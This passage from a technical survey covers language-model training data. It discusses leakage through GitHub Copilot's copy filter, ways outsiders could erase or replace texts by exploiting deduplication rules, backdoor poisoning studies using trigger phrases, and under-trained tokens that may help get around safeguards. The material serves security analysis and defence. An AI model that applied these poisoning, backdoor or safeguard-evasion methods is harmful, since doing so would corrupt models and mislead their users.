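Debenedetti and colleagues also tested an optional filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that millions of people used. The filter blocks suggestions that match code in Copilot's training data. It acts on the model's output and is not a step in preparing the data, but it needs an index of the training data to recognize copied code. Which suggestions it blocks can therefore reveal what is in that index.

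If a filter blocks everything in the training data, any code that gets through was not in the training data. When Copilot fails to produce a piece of code, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may have given it a low probability. Users can switch the filter off, so an outsider can check which happened. If Copilot writes the code with the filter off but not with it on, the filter must have blocked it.

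The researchers used this to find out when GitHub had collected the training data. They chose tqdm, a popular library for displaying progress bars, because its developers change it often and GitHub records the date of each change. They took a random sample of changes whose code was still in the latest version, and tested whether Copilot could produce that code with the filter on. Copilot could produce the code from every sampled change made after October 2021. The test misclassified several earlier changes, but the results shifted clearly at that date. The researchers concluded that GitHub had last collected its data in October 2021.

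This conclusion is easier to trust than most of the others about commercial products because it has some independent support: the training data of other OpenAI models from the same period, including text-davinci-003, ended at the same time. Still, the test covered only one library, and it dates the filter's index rather than the model's training data. If GitHub had updated the index without retraining the model, the test would have given the date of the update. The researchers also believe that GitHub's filter blocks approximate matches, so it could block code that only resembles something in the training data.

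The filter leaks data even if the model has memorized none of it. In a simulation with the open GPT-Neo models, Debenedetti and colleagues recovered about 90% of 1,000 private cryptographic keys that they had added only to the index of such a filter. Differentially private training would not prevent this, because the filter checks the records directly.

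## Ways to change a model through its data preparation

The dependence between texts that leaks information about a corpus can also let an outsider change the corpus, and so change what a model learns. An outsider who publishes a copy of a page could get the page removed from the training data or replaced with an altered version. Neither attack appears to have been tested in published work as of December 2026, so both are inferred from the rules that deduplicators follow. Researchers have studied poisoning with new text much more, and deduplication does little to stop it.

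### Erasing a text

Under delete-all, if someone republishes the chess club's page on another site and a crawler collects both copies, the deduplicator deletes both. If someone copied only one paragraph, a tool that deletes repeated passages would remove that paragraph and leave the rest of the page.

The image experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues come closest to testing how a model is affected when planted copies cause training data to be deleted. Delete-all deduplication removed each planted copy along with its target, so nearly every member the researchers detected was also an image they had erased. But they were testing for membership and did not measure what the models lost.

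*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes withholding training data as an attack that usually requires some control over data collection or curation. Delete-all deduplication would let outsiders withhold any text they could copy. The effect on the model might still be small, because the same facts often appear on other pages. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that a model can sometimes complete a text even after researchers delete it from the training data. Most newer pipelines keep one copy of each page, which prevents this attack.

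### Replacing a text

Under keep-one, the surviving copy could be an altered one, since it only has to be similar enough to match the original. If deduplication compares five-word runs with a threshold of 0.8, a 500-word page still matches after eleven scattered words have changed, which is enough to alter a phone number or the dose of a medicine.

Whether the altered copy survives depends on how the deduplicator selects which copy to keep. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a paper about a large open web corpus, describes keeping one random page from each cluster of duplicates. One altered copy would then replace the original half the time, and nine would replace it 90% of the time.

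Fixed rules for choosing which duplicate to keep make the outcome more predictable. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, keeps the longest copy, so an altered copy with an extra sentence would replace the original. Olmo 3's preference for the most recently crawled page would favour an altered copy that appeared later. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) keeps the first copy in file order, but it matches only texts that are identical after minor clean-up, so an altered copy would not displace the original.

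The nearest measurement is in *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), which reports running a widely used deduplicator on every version of every file in 306 public software repositories. The program keeps whichever version comes first in its input, and Chopra's input order was effectively random with respect to date. The current version survived for 52% of files. For the rest, the program kept an older version, which may lack later bug fixes, or a near-copy from elsewhere in the repository. The study involved no attacker and no model training, but it shows that keeping one of several near-duplicates often discards the version a developer would want.

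Putting the newest versions first raised the share to 94%, and Chopra recommends this. This is sensible within one repository, where outsiders can't normally add versions, but across different websites it would favour anyone who published an altered copy after the original.

The program that produced The Stack v2, a large code corpus, can instead rank copies by licence, then by two measures of popularity, and finally by date. Popularity is probably harder for an attacker to fake than a date. However, as with Reflection's source priorities, a rule that protects against replacement can make membership easier to detect.

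Deduplication can make a model worse even without an attacker. When the FineWeb team deduplicated across all its web crawls, one crawl from 2013 lost about 90% of its text. A model the team trained on the removed text was better than one it trained on the remaining text, which had more advertisements and keyword lists.

### Making a page count for more

The number of copies of a page can also affect how often a model trains on it. *FineWeb2* and *Fine PT-PT Web* both describe recording how many copies were in each duplicate cluster so that developers can repeat the surviving page. *Olmo 3* cites earlier evidence that pages with more copies tend to be of higher quality. An outsider who published many copies of an altered page could therefore make it more likely to survive and give it more influence on the model if it did.

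The Fine PT-PT Web pipeline caps the extra weight that a cluster of duplicates can receive, although a moderately sized cluster would still receive some. FineWeb2's filters also removed an unusually large share of the most heavily duplicated pages, which suggests that those pages were of poor quality.

### Why deduplication is a weak defence against poisoning

Deduplication removes repeated text, but poisoned documents don't have to repeat each other. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish only after a trigger phrase.

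The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Two such documents have almost nothing in common except the trigger, so MinHash would not match them. Souly and colleagues don't report running a deduplicator. A quality filter might catch the gibberish, but it would be less likely to catch the poisoned text for their other backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. That text was ordinary English with its continuation translated into German.

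These backdoors might not persist in a finished product. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers report that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant.

Evidence from the real web also shows that varied text gets past deduplication. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that people use against AI crawlers. Some are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time with an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 704 pages from three sites running such tools:

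| Tool | Pages stored | Distinct pages |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, new text for every request | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes tarpit, different text at every address | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit, small pool of reused pages | 179 | 55 |

Removing identical pages would eliminate most of what the blogger's tarpit contributed but only 16 of the 525 pages from the other two.

Other filters were also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they sampled, yet the public pipeline for the StarCoder2 code model kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, close to the 95.0% it kept of ordinary GitHub code. C4's pipeline kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DataComp-LM's kept 0.1%. Most of the removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and this rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.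 The filters were reacting to the text's format rather than its errors. The team also found one Nepenthes page in the released FineWeb corpus. They did not train models on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

An attacker can also add text to pages that are already unique. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this by replacing real comments on crawled pages with poisoned ones and processing the pages with the Olmo 3 team's tools. They multiplied three rates:

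0.034 (pages with comments) × 0.719 (comments kept when extracting text) × 0.055 (pages that pass the filters) ≈ 0.13%

Adding whole-page deduplication did not change the result, since a comment is usually a small part of a page. Olmo 3 also removes repeated passages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, and the average poisoned comment was well under that at about 38 words. That step would probably miss the comments even if the attacker posted the same words everywhere.

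At this rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a corpus would mean targeting about 190,000 random web pages, only about 6,400 of which would have comments. But 250 may be the wrong number, because the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, over thirty times the length of such a comment.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured that company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

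Authors who mark their work to detect its use in training benefit from the same weakness. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) reports that standard deduplication did not remove such marks. A filter designed to find them caught random strings and templated text easily, but invented facts in ordinary prose were so similar to the rest of the data that removing them would have meant discarding much of it. Varying the wording weakens a mark only slightly, since Shilov and colleagues found that models memorize near-copies almost as well as exact ones.

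### How the routes into web corpora have changed

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poisoned data into a corpus. The first is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets distributed as links instead of files. The buyer then controls what later users download from those domains. Zhang and colleagues cite the estimate that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. The second is to edit Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

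Both routes now matter less for web text. Buying a domain does not change a corpus such as FineWeb, because its developers distribute the text itself. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl accounts for 97%. This makes ordinary websites, including their comment sections, a more important route.

Website owners have also begun to block AI crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so. This is speculative, but if well-maintained sites are more likely to block crawlers, the remaining pages may be easier to poison.

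### Tokens that a model rarely trains on

Preprocessing can also leave a model with tokens it has barely learned. Suppose a gambling site repeats its name thousands of times in the text a developer uses to build a tokenizer, and the name becomes a token. If the developer then filters gambling pages out of the model's training data, the token hardly ever occurs there, and the model doesn't learn what it means.

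Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens, which they named after one of the Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary. The method has three steps:

1. They convert each token to text and tokenize the text again. If this doesn't give the same token, ordinary text can't produce it, and they set it aside.
2. They examine each remaining token's embedding. In most models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token occurs, apart from weight decay, a setting that shrinks parameters slightly at every step. The embeddings of unused tokens therefore end up close to zero.
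3. They take the 2% of tokens that look least trained and prompt the model to repeat them. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and training then adjusts every token at every step. The unused ones all move in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compare each token's embedding e with it:

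distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance suggests that the model has rarely trained on the token. The researchers checked their method on a version of OLMo, whose training data is public. The measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing only the top 2% of tokens found about nine in ten of those found by testing the whole vocabulary.

They confirmed rarely trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Models that share a tokenizer show the effect of a mismatch in data:

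| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, built from the Pile | GPT-NeoX 20B, trained on the Pile | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX, built from the Pile | OLMo 1.7 7B, trained on other data | 178 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B, from another developer | 200 |

In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested were confirmed failures. Because so many of the top 2% failed, there were probably more in the rest of the vocabulary.

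Besides filtering, BPE can leave rarely used tokens in a vocabulary because it keeps the shorter tokens from which it builds longer ones. For example, "TheNitrome" stays in GPT-2's vocabulary even though it rarely occurs except as part of "TheNitromeFan". Such tokens can also come from a single file, as in StarCoder2, where researchers traced several Swiss German tokens to one file of solutions for a word game.

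A model may be unable to repeat a token that rarely appeared in its training data. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often produced a different word and then could not tell the two apart, or began repeating themselves. One token appeared to make GPT-4o stop writing. Land and Bartolo warn that such tokens could break applications that process text from outside sources, or help users get around a model's safeguards.

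Newer models also have trouble with rare tokens, as GPT-5 did in the LessWrong translation test. Land and Bartolo suggested preventing such tokens by limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. Jain and colleagues tested a similar limit for whole websites in 2026, but as a defence against membership inference.

An outsider might be able to create a rarely trained token deliberately, by repeating a string on pages that the developer uses to train the tokenizer but later filters out of the model's training data. A meaningless string would do little more than waste a place in the vocabulary, but if the string were the name of a person or product, the model might handle that name badly wherever it appeared. Developers can catch such tokens by running Land and Bartolo's checks after a small training run, before they commit to the vocabulary.
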